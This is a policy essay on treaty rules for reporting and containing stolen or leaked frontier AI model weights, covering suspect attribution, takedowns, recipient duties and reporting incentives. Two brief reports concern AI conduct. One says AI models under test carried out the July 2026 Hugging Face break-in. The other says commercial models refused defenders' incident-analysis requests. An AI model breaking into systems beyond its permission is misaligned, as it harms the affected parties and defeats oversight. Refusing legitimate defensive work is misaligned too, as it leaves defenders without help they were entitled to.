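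American officials had been criticised for thin evidence before. In an April memo, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). When officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over Kimi K3 in July, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The September advisory was more detailed than the earlier accusations (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

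China responded the next day. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged Washington to stop "making unfounded accusations and smearing China". The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

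Even so, the two governments held AI talks twelve days after the advisory, during consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. They announced their channel for AI incidents six days later.

Penalties came more slowly. In June the Trump administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October it had still not blacklisted Chinese developers over distillation, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A rule restricting Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November.

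By late November Z.AI was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at American companies. Zhou reports that Anthropic says its measures cut the amount of extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%. The agencies had recommended defences of this kind, so the advisory may have helped, but they could have made the same recommendation without naming anyone.

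### Whether accusations deter

Accusing a state doesn't reliably stop its hackers. When the United States blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack in April 2021, it also imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. By October, Microsoft had warned more than 140 technology resellers and service providers that the group behind that hack had targeted them since May.

The history of Chinese commercial espionage is more encouraging. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and in September 2015 President Xi promised that China would not steal trade secrets for commercial gain. FireEye found in June 2016 that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun more than a year before Xi's promise, and FireEye thought China's military reforms might also explain it. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding.

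Public accusations can still strengthen the rule the accused state has broken. China denied stealing American personnel records in 2015, and Russia denied the SolarWinds hack. Drawing on the Nicaragua judgment, Kurosaki argues that denying the conduct leaves the rule's authority intact, whereas claiming a right to do it would weaken the rule. A state accused of stealing weights would probably deny it too, whereas China's commerce ministry openly defended distillation.

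### Arguments for naming the suspect in the notice

Partner governments need to know whom to defend against. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Different thieves would use a stolen model against different targets and in different ways.
2. A government that knows who the thief is can prepare for the likely attacks.
3. The notice cannot give it the same help without a name.

The first two are reasonable, but the third is usually false. The notifying state can say that power companies are the likely target without naming the suspected state, and its notice to technical teams already includes traces of the thief's tools. Sometimes a government does need the name. For example, if a company from the suspected state maintains the computers in another country's hospitals, that country's government needs to know whom to keep out. The notifying state can tell it privately.

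Another argument is that silence protects the thief. A government is more likely to steal if it expects no penalty, and other governments can't jointly penalise a thief that nobody has named. This depends on the penalty being large enough to deter theft, which the SolarWinds case gives reason to doubt. It also supports accusing the thief publicly at some point, rather than naming it in a confidential notice on the second day, which would do it no public harm.

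### Arguments against

Naming a state early risks accusing the wrong one, because hackers can plant false evidence. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. They had forged part of their code to resemble the work of a North Korean group, and some researchers at first saw a link to North Korea. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The culprit also may not be a state. When Hugging Face announced the break-in of July 2026, it did not know that the intruders were AI models OpenAI was testing. A government under pressure to name someone might well have named a foreign intelligence service.

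An accused state may retaliate, or stop answering messages just when investigators need its help. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel within three weeks of the September advisory, which is evidence against assuming the worst. But the advisory mainly accused companies, and directly accusing an intelligence service of stealing a frontier model would be more serious.

Just naming the suspected state can reveal how a government identified it. Suppose the developer's logs lead only to a rented server in a third country, but the notice names the state behind the theft. That state can work out that someone intercepted its messages or that it has an informer.

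Requiring the notice to name the suspected state would delay it. Before a government accuses another, its intelligence agencies have to compare evidence, its diplomats have to consider the consequences, and its allies may want a say. All of this would have to happen before anyone warns hospitals. This is the strongest argument against naming the state, because it applies even when the suspicion is correct.

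### When the suspect is a party to the treaty

The hardest case is a suspect that has joined the treaty, because the notifying state owes it a warning too. If American investigators suspected Chinese intelligence of copying a listed model, China would still receive a prompt and detailed notice under the rules proposed earlier, because it has frontier developers of its own. The thieves would then learn which servers the investigators had found.

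Leaving China out altogether would work badly. A notice sent to a hundred other states would probably reach Beijing anyway, and omitting China from the list would amount to an accusation. The suspicion that China is the thief could also be wrong. If a criminal gang has the model, Chinese hospitals need the warning as much as hospitals elsewhere.

The suspected state should therefore receive the short notice when all other parties do, but not the details. If it asks why, the notifying state can cite an active investigation, one of the agreed grounds for withholding information. The notifying state should be able to cite the same ground to states it does not suspect, so that doing so reveals less about which state it suspects.

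Even then, if China is the only country with frontier developers left out of the early notice, the reason will be obvious. The United States could hide its suspicion by sending the early notice only to states whose help it needs and telling all other countries with laboratories on the sixth day. Those laboratories would lose up to four days' warning, which is too much to lose if the thief's method would work on them.

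If the suspected state also hosts the data centre, sending the early notice would mean asking it to preserve evidence against itself. Before the notice goes out, the developer should get copies of the logs from the data centre company, and its rental contract should give it the right to those copies.

A government could also abuse this exception by calling a rival a suspect just to keep it uninformed. When invoking the exception, the government should have to record its evidence for the same reviewer who checks its other reasons for withholding information.

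### Asking the suspected state first

Before publicly accusing a state, the notifying state could contact it through a technical channel set up in advance. The notifying state's duty office would send its counterpart a few server addresses and times, ask it to preserve the records and find out who controlled the machines, and allow seven days for an answer. The notice to all parties would still go out on schedule.

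The message wouldn't accuse anyone. In the UN experts' view, such messages do not imply responsibility, so the recipient could help without admitting guilt. The recipient might discover that criminals had hijacked the servers.

A suspected state's response to a request for help is evidence of whether it is guilty, but not proof. Suppose officials are 70% sure that a state is guilty. They think an innocent state would help in 60% of cases, and a guilty one would help in 20% to look innocent. If the state helps, the probability of guilt falls to about 44%. If it refuses, the probability rises to about 82%. These figures are invented, but they show why officials should not treat a refusal as proof of guilt, because innocent governments also refuse, particularly when they distrust the sender.

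The main drawback of sending questions is that a guilty state learns which servers investigators have found, and it can then wipe them. Officials should therefore copy what they can reach before sending the questions, and leave out any address they know only from a secret source.

Private contact may also change nothing. American officials privately warned Moscow about election interference in August and September 2016, then publicly accused Russia on 7 October. WikiLeaks began publishing another batch of stolen emails that day. Still, a mistaken accusation is much harder to withdraw than a question. The two governments could ask such questions through the US–China incident channel if they use it regularly. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) is about the need for regular contact.

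### Four possible rules

| Rule | Failures it avoids | Failures it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Never name a suspect | Delay, false accusations, exposed sources | Rumours replace findings, and the thief pays no public price |
| May name a suspect | A notice held up for lack of a name | Governments accuse rivals and spare friends |
| Must name a suspect above a stated confidence | Favouritism, if officials are honest about their confidence | Delay, exposed sources, and arguments over percentages |
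| Name a suspect only in a separate later statement | Delay, and most hasty accusations | The statement may never come |

A confidence threshold depends partly on officials' judgment. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence in a finding about Russia's election interference, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. If the treaty set the threshold at 80%, officials who preferred not to name the state could put their confidence at 75%. One in five accusations made at exactly 80% confidence would also be wrong. And a thief state that knew the rule could infer from not being named that the evidence against it was weak.

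A separate statement is the best of the four options because other countries get their warning whether or not anyone proves who stole the weights. The statement should make clear whether the finding is technical, political or legal, how confident the government is, and what the suspected state replied. It should also include some evidence that other governments can check.

The risk that no statement ever comes is harder to deal with. The quarterly progress reports could show whether the search for the culprit is continuing, but a treaty can't realistically force a government to accuse an ally or expose an intelligence source. Other states that receive the technical details can investigate for themselves, and one with less to lose may be willing to accuse the culprit.

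## What states must do after a notice arrives

The nuclear theft rule requires states to act on warnings as well as send them. Article 5(2) of the CPPNM, as published by the Centre for International Law, requires them to cooperate "to the maximum feasible extent" in recovering stolen nuclear material for any state that asks. They must coordinate their efforts, help on request, and "ensure the return" of any material they recover. Under Article 2A, each state must also have rapid measures to locate and, where appropriate, recover missing material.

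The convention leaves the states concerned to work out how they will cooperate. That may be tolerable for a stolen canister, which can't be copied, but whoever holds stolen weights can copy them while the states negotiate. A treaty on weights should therefore settle in advance who does what.

### What recovery can mean for a copy

A state that finds a copy of stolen weights should delete it, keeping one sealed copy offline only if a court needs the evidence. Returning the weights is nearly pointless, because the developer still has the originals, and would give thieves another chance to intercept them.

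A state that can't reach the stolen copy can still make it harder to run by denying the thief computing power. It can also refuse to use the model, which removes one possible buyer, and prepare its hospitals and power companies for attacks. The CPPNM has a precedent for preparation too, since Article 2A requires states to limit the radiological consequences of sabotage.

Article 7 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material makes unauthorised possession of nuclear material a crime, but only if it causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. Prosecutors could rarely prove this about possession of a copy of model weights. For thefts by private actors, knowingly keeping or using the weights should be a crime without proof of actual or likely harm.

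### Sealing the breach and removing public copies

The developer acts first, cancelling the stolen passwords, blocking large outgoing transfers and checking its other copies of the weights. In the United States, its authority to do this comes mainly from its control over its own systems and its contracts with data centres. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately, and the European Commission can demand further measures.

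Governments can move quickly against a developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). After a theft, such an order would stop the developer's customers from using the model, but the thief could still use it.

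If the weights appear on a public website, the developer can ask the site to remove them. In the United States, developers usually do this under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. The act protects a website from liability for infringing files if it removes them promptly. But copyright requires a human author, and nobody chooses the individual weights of a model, so a website could reasonably doubt that the developer owns any copyright in them.

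Trade secret law fits weights better but gives the developer little power over websites. Another American law, Section 230, shields websites from most claims about what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The 2016 act that lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets does not count as an intellectual property law under this exception, according to a note in the official text, govinfo's *Economic espionage*, so a website could probably ignore a developer's trade secret complaint.

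The EU's Digital Services Act covers any content that breaks EU or national law, including trade secret law. A website that ignores a well-founded report may lose its protection from liability.

The same two laws also cover removing search results, which hides the files from casual users. Torrents are harder to stop because no central website holds the files. Downloaders pass pieces to one another, and anyone with a short link can join. EU courts can order internet providers to block sites that infringe copyright, but the EU's Trade Secrets Directive has no comparable provision. American courts rarely order such blocks. In either place, users can get around a block by using a virtual private network or sharing the link in a chat.

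### Denying computing power and seizing servers

A thief without AI chips has to rent them, so governments should warn cloud companies early. A company that has received a description of the stolen model can't easily claim ignorance, which limits what it may lawfully do. BIS's *General Prohibitions*, part of the US export rules, bar anyone from storing, using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes using a secret unlawful for anyone who should have known it was stolen.

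The American rule applies only if the export was illegal, which isn't always the case when weights are sent abroad. A Biden-era rule put some weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Without that rule, whether an export is illegal depends largely on which country the weights go to and who will use them. The Commerce Department can also require a licence by sending a company a letter, without first consulting the public. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers. EU governments can similarly require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may help make weapons of mass destruction.

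Cloud companies can look for new customers who suddenly rent dozens of top chips, but thousands of honest customers do the same, and the companies often can't see what a customer is running. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments share more information about computing resources, though they are writing about runaway AI systems rather than theft. Neither approach works against a thief who uses his own chips.

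Police can seize the servers holding the weights if they know where the servers are. American law punishes stealing a trade secret for a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison, and commercial theft with up to 10. Both offences also cover people who knowingly possess a stolen secret, and courts can order the secret forfeited and destroyed. Prosecutors can often add computer fraud, wire fraud or stolen property charges, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* explains.

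A developer can also ask an American court to seize a copy without warning the person who has it. The statute, as published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, allows this only in extraordinary circumstances. The developer must show that the person has the secret and would hide or move it if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days and, until then, keep any seized drive off the internet unless both sides agree otherwise. This procedure would suit a case where an employee took the weights home on a portable drive.

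In the EU, a 2013 directive requires the member states it binds to make breaking into computer systems a crime, and courts can order the destruction of files that contain a stolen trade secret. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one country ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request. The United States and nearly all EU countries belong to the convention, but China and Russia don't. A thief can therefore escape these measures by keeping a backup in a country that won't cooperate. If an intelligence service holds the weights, no foreign police force will raid its data centre.

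The last measure is to make attacks that use the model less likely to succeed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian federal agencies to install security updates, but it can mostly only advise private companies. EU authorities can give binding instructions to power companies, hospitals and other essential organisations under NIS2. Security updates help even if no copies of the model are found, but they can't protect old equipment for which no update exists.

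### How fast leaked files spread

No one has yet tested these measures on a stolen frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The most useful recent evidence comes from a leak of ordinary software.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a 60-megabyte file from which anyone could reconstruct the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Within hours the code had spread across GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub then disabled a network of more than 8,100 repositories, or project folders. It could disable them all at once because they were linked copies, called forks, and Anthropic had said that most of them infringed its rights.

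Many of the forks held no leaked code. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic soon reduced its takedown demand to just under a hundred copies. By then a programmer had used a rival company's AI to rewrite the core of the tool in another language, and that version stayed online. Something similar could happen with weights, because distilling a leaked model produces a new model that shares no files with the original.

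GitHub can remove many linked copies quickly. In November 2026 it processed a complaint from the games company Take-Two against 3,007 repositories, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026). Separate copies take more work because copyright owners normally have to investigate and name each fork, under a policy GitHub announced in 2014 in *A Better DMCA Process*. If a user can fix the problem by changing the files, GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* allows about one business day to do so. These figures don't include copies that people had already saved on their own computers.

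Weights should spread more slowly than source code because they are so much bigger:

| File | Size | Download at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code source file | 60 megabytes | 5 seconds |
| Trillion-weight model, compressed | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours |
| Trillion-weight model, full size | 2 terabytes | 44 hours |

Few people have the chips to run a frontier model, so websites would have some time to act after a leak, but probably days rather than weeks.

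Modified versions would make the job harder, because a website would have to recognise variants whose files no longer match the original. By the end of 2024, Meta counted more than 85,000 models on the website Hugging Face that other people had made from its open-weight Llama models. Variants multiplied that quickly when they were legal and nobody was trying to stop them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall or contain weights once they are public.

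### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of removing each copy, whatever happens to the others. With one copy, they have a 90% chance of complete success. With two, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and it keeps falling:

| Independent copies | Chance that none survives | Gain from making certain of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 percentage points |
| 5 | 59% | 6.6 points |
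| 10 | 35% | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.06 points |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0003 points |

The last column shows that one perfect takedown is more than 150 times as valuable when there is one copy as when there are 50.

The chance of removing every copy of the weights depends on how many copies must be removed separately. Thousands of linked forks on GitHub count as roughly one, because the site can disable them together. But a single copy that the authorities cannot remove, such as one in a foreign intelligence service's data centre, makes complete removal impossible.

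A takedown can delay the spread of the weights even when there is no hope of removing every copy. If the number of copies doubles every day, removing 90% of them sets the spread back by a little over three days, and removing 99% sets it back by almost seven. A three-day delay could help a hospital a lot while it is halfway through installing an update, but very little a month later.

### Private thefts and public leaks

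If a private actor steals the weights, the authorities should put most of their effort into containment while there may be only a few copies. Containment is most likely to work against an employee or a criminal, who may keep the weights on one drive or one rented server. The authorities also have good reason to keep quiet, since a thief who feels hunted may make more copies. If a foreign state has the weights, containment will almost certainly fail, and other states should start preparing at once.

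After a public leak, containment is no longer realistic, and the developer's legal grounds for demanding removal also weaken. Information that everyone can get is no longer a trade secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted a program for copying DVDs, partly because the program was already widely available. Copyright in weights is also doubtful, so a developer could soon have no legal basis for demanding removal.

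A treaty should therefore require each party to have a separate power to order the removal of listed models that have leaked. An order could last 30 days and be renewed only while removal still noticeably slows the spread. It should lapse once open-weight models are as capable as the leaked one.

### Four duties for recipients

States that receive a notice should have these duties:

1. They must not acquire, run or study the stolen weights, or let their agencies and contractors do so.
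2. They must follow the notice's sharing labels and use its contents only for defence and investigation.
3. They must report any sighting of a copy to the notifying state within 24 hours.
4. If the notifying state asks for help, they must preserve the evidence it specifies within 24 hours and say within three days what else they can do.

The ban on studying the weights will be controversial, because studying a model helps a government defend against it. While the theft is not publicly known, a government can ask the notifying state to have the developer run tests instead. After a public leak, the treaty should allow defensive research, since criminals will be studying the model anyway.

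Nobody can check whether an intelligence service is secretly breaking the ban. But many governments require lawyers to approve their intelligence services' operations, and a clear prohibition gives those lawyers a reason to refuse. Current American law wouldn't give them one, because its trade secret chapter exempts "otherwise lawful" activity by US government bodies. If American spies came across weights stolen from a Chinese laboratory, that chapter would not stop them from using the model.

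States that receive a notice should report suspected sightings of the model to the notifying state, as well as confirmed ones. A cloud company may find a file that matches a fingerprint, or police may see the model for sale on a criminal forum. The notifying state can compare reports from all recipients, while each recipient sees only its own.

The duty to answer requests comes from the sabotage rule in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), under which a state must "promptly decide and notify" whether it can help and on what terms. The state can refuse, but it must still reply promptly. The deadline for preserving evidence should be shorter because many companies delete their logs automatically.

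### Would takedowns threaten open-weight research?

Researchers who work with open-weight models could reasonably fear these powers. The Claude Code case shows that a hurried takedown can remove lawful work. Jennifer Urban and colleagues found in 2016 that nearly 30% of the automated takedown requests they examined were of questionable validity. A government might also claim that a foreign competitor's open-weight model was a stolen copy and demand its removal everywhere.

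Wrongly removing a model could also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, the commercial models it first tried refused requests that contained real attack code. The team finished analysing more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own servers, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes. If a website had wrongly removed GLM 5.2 that week, a team without its own copy would have lost a useful tool.

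These are good reasons to limit the power rather than abandon it. An order should name particular files, and the developer should have to show that they match a fingerprint it registered before the theft. Orders should never cover a whole network of forks, or models that only imitate the stolen one. They should also exempt articles, test results and discussion of the leak. Anyone whose files are taken down should get a decision from an independent reviewer within three days, because under the DMCA a user who objects normally waits at least ten business days to get the files back.

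These limits will let some modified copies survive. That makes little difference after a public leak, because many copies will survive anyway. After a private theft, there should be few public files to remove and little lawful speech at risk.

### Could a recipient exploit the notice?

A government that learns of a theft might try to buy the weights from the thief, or use his method to steal from another laboratory. Dividing the notice into parts reduces this risk, because most governments would receive neither the method nor the locations of the thief's servers. A thief who wants to sell can also approach buyers himself, so they may have the chance to buy even without a notice.

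States that host servers are a greater risk because they need the details to help. Their police could seize the stolen model, report that they had deleted it and pass a copy to their intelligence service. The notifying state could ask to have one of its own officials present at the seizure, and for the drives to stay sealed until both sides had checked them. That would deter casual copying, but the police could still make a copy before the official arrived. If the notifying state distrusts the host that much, it may do better to ask the host only to disconnect the server, and accept that it will never learn what was on it.

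## Getting states to report when silence is cheaper

A government that knows of a theft often has good reasons not to report it. Reporting reveals that one of the country's leading companies could not protect its most valuable files. Customers may leave, foreign users may demand compensation, and rival intelligence services learn that someone has breached the developer's defences. The warning mostly helps hospitals, power companies and laboratories in other countries, which face none of these consequences.

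### What a government has to weigh

Suppose reporting a theft would cost a country $100 million in lost business and embarrassment. If its government keeps quiet and the theft is discovered anyway, the country loses the same $100 million, plus another $50 million because the government hid it. A warning would save other countries $500 million, but a self-interested government ignores that benefit.

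If the government sees a 20% chance of exposure, silence costs it 20% of $150 million, or $30 million on average. Reporting costs $100 million. The government will report only if:

*cost of reporting < chance of exposure × (cost of exposure + penalty for hiding)*

With these figures, the chance of exposure would have to be above two-thirds. A treaty can try to raise that chance, increase the penalty for hiding a theft, or make reporting cheaper by offering help and limiting how other states react:

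| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $30 million |
| Chance of exposure rises from 20% to 40% | $100 million | $60 million |
| Penalty for hiding rises from $50 million to $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Help and limits on reactions save a reporting state $40 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| All of these | $60 million | $100 million |

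No single change is enough, but together they make reporting a better choice than silence. With the higher penalty, and if reporting did less harm to a government, it would report once the chance of exposure passed 24%.

Real decisions differ from this in two ways. The harm from reporting comes immediately, whereas exposure may come after the minister has left office, which makes silence more tempting. The first person to decide is often a mayor, a hospital director or a company lawyer rather than a minister, and that person could lose their job.

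### SARS: 87 days

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. China told WHO about the outbreak 87 days later, on 11 February 2003, the day after WHO had asked about rumours of deaths there. Ten days after China's report, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The epidemic killed 774 people.

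China had not broken the health regulations, because at the time they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Chinese law also treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a local doctor who warned the public was taking a legal risk.

The concealment continued in Beijing until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists in April that hospitals there had far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. Jiang had done more than any treaty to make exposure likely, and China's own leaders imposed the penalty.

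### COVID-19: a faster answer, but not a complete one

Governments rewrote the health regulations after SARS, and COVID-19 was the hardest test of the new version. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, reconstructed the first weeks of the pandemic in a May 2021 report.

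On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health authority sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked within hours, and WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources the next day. China answered WHO late, but only four days after the leak, much faster than in 2003.

The early information left out the most important fact, that the virus was spreading between people. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm this until 20 January. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, though the panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Many governments then did little in February, so even prompt notice would not have guaranteed that they acted quickly.

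In *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, Berman and Sharma (2024) think China probably hesitated to report COVID-19 because it feared border closures and lost trade. That is plausible, but local officials had their own motives. On 3 January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. A rule that changes only the national government's incentives would leave people like him unprotected.

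### Omicron: punished within a day

South Africa reported the Omicron variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, 15 days after doctors took the earliest known sample. Its scientists announced the discovery on 25 November, and that evening Britain said it would ban flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries from 29 November until 31 December, which covered much of the region's summer tourist season.

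Governments imposed travel bans on the countries that first reported the Omicron variant, although it was already present elsewhere. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November 2021. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting new variants.

South Africa's decision to report is consistent with the payoff comparison, because it could have kept silent for only a few days. Its laboratories routinely published their findings, and scientists had already posted matching sequences from Botswana and Hong Kong, so the chance of exposure was close to 100%. A government that knows of an undisclosed weight theft has no such pressure to report, and it might remember what happened to South Africa.

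### Ruthenium: detected, but never admitted

In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The plume crossed Romania between 29 September and 3 October, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*. In the last week of September, ruthenium-106 concentrations were high at four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel.

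An international inquiry into the ruthenium release met in January and April 2018 but lacked the data to verify any explanation, The Watchers reported in 2019. In July 2019, the French researcher Olivier Masson and about 70 other experts published an analysis of more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Their paper, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, rules out a crashed satellite and a release in Romania. It points to a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. Nobody had yet reported an incident at any Russian nuclear facility, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

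If Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the Early Notification Convention, because the levels that reached other countries were too low to harm anyone. The case still shows that other countries can detect a release without exposing the government responsible. Scientists took almost 22 months to build a strong case, and the suspected state faced few consequences for denying it.

Unlike with ruthenium, an investigator who finds a copy of stolen weights can match it to the developer's fingerprints and so identify the state that should have reported the theft, but finding a copy is difficult.

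### Asking a government directly

Article 9 of the health regulations allows WHO to use other sources, such as news stories and doctors' messages, instead of waiting for a government to report. According to WHO (2023), its staff scan 60,000 pieces of information in an average month and find about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to 35 new events. They post about ten events a month on the secure site for national contacts.

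Under Article 10, WHO must then ask the state concerned to verify the reports WHO has received, and the state must reply within a day. A government that could have said nothing before the request now has to confirm the event, admit that it doesn't know, or lie to an international body. Lying is riskier than silence because, if the truth comes out, officials can't blame a false answer on slow paperwork.

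A secretariat for weight breaches should have the power to ask a government whether a theft has taken place if it receives a credible tip. The government would have to question the developer and reply. It may not know the answer yet when it first replies, so it should also have to set a date for a fuller reply.

A thief could send an anonymous tip about his own theft to find out whether the developer had noticed. The secretariat should therefore never tell the source how the government replied. The source may still learn of the theft from the general notice, but no earlier than everyone else.

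WHO's rule on sources would also need to change. Under Article 9, WHO must make the information it receives available to states and may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so. A tip about stolen weights would probably come from an employee or a spy, so confidentiality should be the default.

Increasing the penalty for hiding a theft is much harder. The health regulations contain no fines, and states can take a dispute to arbitration only if they agree to it. A treaty on weights could at least provide for publishing a finding that a government had hidden a theft. It could also cut off the government's access to detailed notices for a year, but that would make the country's laboratories easier to rob, and they may have done nothing wrong. The government should still receive the short notices, because its hospitals need them.

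### Limiting how other states react

Article 43 of the health regulations is meant to prevent reactions like the one to Omicron. A state may go beyond WHO's advice, but its measures must be based on scientific evidence and must not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months.

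The article did little to help South Africa. WHO had called for borders to stay open, but it could not overrule states that closed them. The American travel ban ended after 32 days, long before any three-month review was due, but by then hotels and airlines had lost their bookings.

After a weight theft, foreign governments might ban the developer's products or cancel its contracts. A treaty could require any such ban to have a specific security reason, such as evidence that the thief can exploit the model in hospitals. The ban should lapse after 14 days unless the government shows that the danger remains. This would be quicker than Article 43, but it would prevent only some of the lost business, because no treaty can stop a private bank from switching to another developer. Governments will also insist on choosing their own suppliers, particularly for defence.

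### Reporting without blame

Aviation has long protected people who report mistakes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, investigators look for the causes of an accident to prevent another and do not assign blame or liability. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have also been able to report unsafe events to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

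The NASA scheme is the better precedent for reporting stolen or leaked weights. A crash is obvious, but often only the crew knows about a near miss. Similarly, a security engineer may be the only person who knows that an intruder read the weight files.

Experts at The Future Society's 2025 meeting thought that punitive rules discourage companies from disclosing incidents, voluntary schemes miss serious harm, and purely mandatory schemes can produce poor reports that companies file only to comply. That suggests combining a duty to report with protection for companies that report promptly.

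The law could bar a regulator from using a promptly filed report as evidence for a fine, but leave it free to investigate the breach independently. Companies will find this less reassuring than full immunity, since the regulator would still learn from the report where to look. But full immunity would be hard to defend if a developer had ignored warnings for months.

Aviation encourages people to report incidents by protecting their licences, but this works less well for states, which don't have licences. The treaty could provide that a state's notice is not an admission that it failed to protect the weights. That would help the state resist some demands for compensation, but reporting the theft or leak would still be embarrassing.

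### Help in return for a report

Governments are trying to strike this kind of bargain over diseases. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement's planned pathogen-sharing system, countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and receive a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Governments adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left the details of the system to an annex, which they were still negotiating in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *They Are Going To Kill Us* (2026).

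The states most likely to owe notices about frontier models are rich, so money would not persuade them to report, but access to other countries' server logs and help from their police might. The duty to preserve evidence within 24 hours, proposed earlier for recipients, should therefore apply only when the requesting state has sent a notice. A government that hides a theft would then have to investigate without that help.

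This incentive is strongest when the thief has used servers in several countries and the government hopes to catch him. It is weak when investigators already know that a foreign intelligence service has the files and that no police force can recover them. Poorer countries that host data centres may need practical help instead, such as a team to examine the machines, and the treaty could promise one within two days of a report.

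### What governments accepted after COVID-19

The latest amendments to the health regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. Several of them affect the incentive to report:

- A government that lacks the information to complete the checklist now "should" keep WHO informed. Previously it "may" have done so.
- WHO's Director-General may help arrange talks between a country that imposes travel restrictions and a country that suffers from them.
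- A new financing mechanism is meant to help poorer countries find money for disease surveillance, though it is not a new fund.
- A committee of all parties will help countries carry out the regulations, but in a "non-punitive" way.

Governments did not accept the Independent Panel's proposal that WHO be allowed to publish information about outbreaks without the prior approval of the state concerned. Berman and Sharma find that the new mechanisms are mostly soft, consultative or voluntary. They conclude that governments can still agree on such rules if they don't have to accept strict enforcement.

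Eleven states initially rejected even these amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said they needed their parliaments' approval first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty.

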